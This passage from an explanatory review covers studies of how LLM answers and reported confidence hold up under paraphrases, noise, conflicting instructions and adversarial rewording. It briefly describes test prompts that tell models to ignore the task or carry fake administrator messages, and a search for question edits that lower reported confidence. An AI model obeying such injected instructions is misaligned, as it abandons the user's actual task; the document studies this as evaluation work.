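| Unanswerable question | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

Accuracy over all perturbations fell at the highest severity from 98% to 65% for o4-mini and from 94% to 46% for Gemini. These figures greatly overstate how fragile the models' answers were, because the highest level includes problems with an impossible premise, where the right response is to object to the question instead of giving a number. For paraphrases, noise, formatting and added context, both models kept at least 80% of their original accuracy at every level.

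Conflicting instructions lowered the scores of all four models, but some of those tests are hard to interpret. At the higher levels, the added text is an instruction to ignore the task or a fake message from an administrator. As with "Respond falsely", it is debatable whether the original number is still the right response to the whole prompt.

Small differences in the table mean little. Phi-4-mini did 5 points better with extra background than without it, probably because of chance or the mix of problems that passed the checks. GPT-4o-mini's results are more puzzling. It started 17 points ahead of Phi-4-mini but fell behind when the problem contained irrelevant sentences, and its accuracy had already dropped sharply at the mildest level. It may be unusually easy to distract. But the scoring program took the last number in a reply when it couldn't find a marked answer, and GPT-4o-mini wrote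 out its working, so the program could also have marked some correct replies wrong. Reading a sample of the replies would help settle this.

### Five ways to rewrite an instruction

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, worked on a much larger scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, using five strategies: paraphrasing, adding unrelated background, changing the style, introducing ambiguity and adding typos. Qwen-Plus responded to all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast graded the responses from 1 to 100. For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean of its 11 grades and their standard deviation. Across instructions, they fitted the line

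$$\text{mean} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2 = 0.70$$

They call this a "scaling law", meaning that prompts that perform better are also more robust. The correlation is strong, but much of it comes from the scale having a maximum, because a prompt with a mean near 100 can't also have a large spread. If all 11 responses get 95, the mean is 95 and the standard deviation is 0. If three of them drop to 45, the mean falls to 81 and the standard deviation rises to 22.

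The spread also combines several causes. Each prompt got one response and one grade, so the effect of wording can't be separated from random variation in the response and the grading. The variants also weren't all equivalent, since adding "roughly" or a conditional clause can change what counts as a good response. Xie and colleagues checked that their five strategies altered the prompts in different ways, but this doesn't show that the task stayed the same.

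They found that adding technical terms and explicit directions to a prompt reduced the variance of the grades by 40.7% on programming tasks. Some of the original variation may therefore have come from the model interpreting vague requests in different but reasonable ways. Vague instructions are a poor starting point for a stress test because a changed response may be just as good as the original.

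### When the answer holds

How much more we should trust an answer because it holds depends on how often wrong answers also hold. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and right answers hold under a test 90% of the time. If wrong answers hold 50% of the time, an answer that holds has an 81% chance of being right, and one that changes has a 32% chance. If wrong answers hold 85% of the time, those chances are 71% and 61%, so the test gives us almost no information.

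Wrong answers often stay the same when a question is perturbed, as Wu and colleagues' experiments with "biased" questions showed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave the same answer to every paraphrase on 70% to 85% of multiple-choice questions on average. Some models were far more consistent, often with low accuracy.

A few successful tests are also weak evidence that an answer is stable. If an answer holds on five independently chosen wordings, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If it holds on 30, the limit is about 10%, and with 59 it falls below 5%. Paraphrases from one writer model tend to resemble each other, so the real limits are higher.

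Another useful test changes the question so that the correct answer also changes. A model that answers 12 for "24 = 2p" should answer 8 for "24 = 3p", and if it still gives 12, its consistency came from habit rather than from understanding the equation. Golsefid's unanswerable questions work this way, since the correct response is no longer a number but to point out the problem or decline to answer. The models did this at least 92% of the time when a problem lacked essential information. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini did so only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly carried on with the arithmetic.

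### When only the confidence moves

A model can give the same answer but report different confidence in it. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small changes to questions that would lower the confidence a model reports. In one experiment, they accepted only changes that left the answer the same. Reported confidence still fell by an average of 9.2 points out of 100 on Llama-3-8B and 5.0 points on GPT-3.5, both now old models.

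How the model was asked for its confidence made a large difference. GPT-3.5's confidence fell by about 1 point on average when it gave only an answer and a rating, and by about 14 points when it also rated each step of its reasoning. Some of the drops may have been appropriate, because the method allowed missing and swapped words as long as a similarity score stayed high enough, and a person would also be less sure of an answer to a garbled question.

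Reported confidence also sometimes barely moved when answers changed. On AdvGLUE's film-review sentences, which researchers had selected because they mislead models, accuracy dropped but reported confidence fell by 5% at most. Obadinma and Zhu also removed words from questions one by one, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even with most of the question gone. A high confidence rating is therefore weak evidence that the model has used the question at all.

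Harmless rewordings have a much smaller effect than ones found by search. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence methods on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and reworded only the instruction around it, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They then measured how much the confidence score varied when the answer stayed the same. For self-reported confidence, the average standard deviation was only 1 to 2 points on the SciQ and PopQA datasets. This result is compatible with Obadinma and Zhu's larger drops, which show the worst case for changes to questions rather than the typical case for changes to instructions.

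Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changes when it should. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much the scores for the most common and least common answers differed, beyond the variation among answers with the same meaning. For self-reported confidence, this extra difference was 3 points on SciQ and 7 on PopQA, compared with about 20 to 25 points for the best methods. One method scored zero by design because it uses only the question to estimate whether the model will know the answer.

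A simulation in the same paper shows why calibration doesn't reveal this problem. Xia and colleagues created a confidence score based only on the difficulty of each question. Its calibration error of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 look excellent, but it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical scores. If a stress test changes "Canberra" to "Sydney", a score like that can't help the tester decide which answer to believe.
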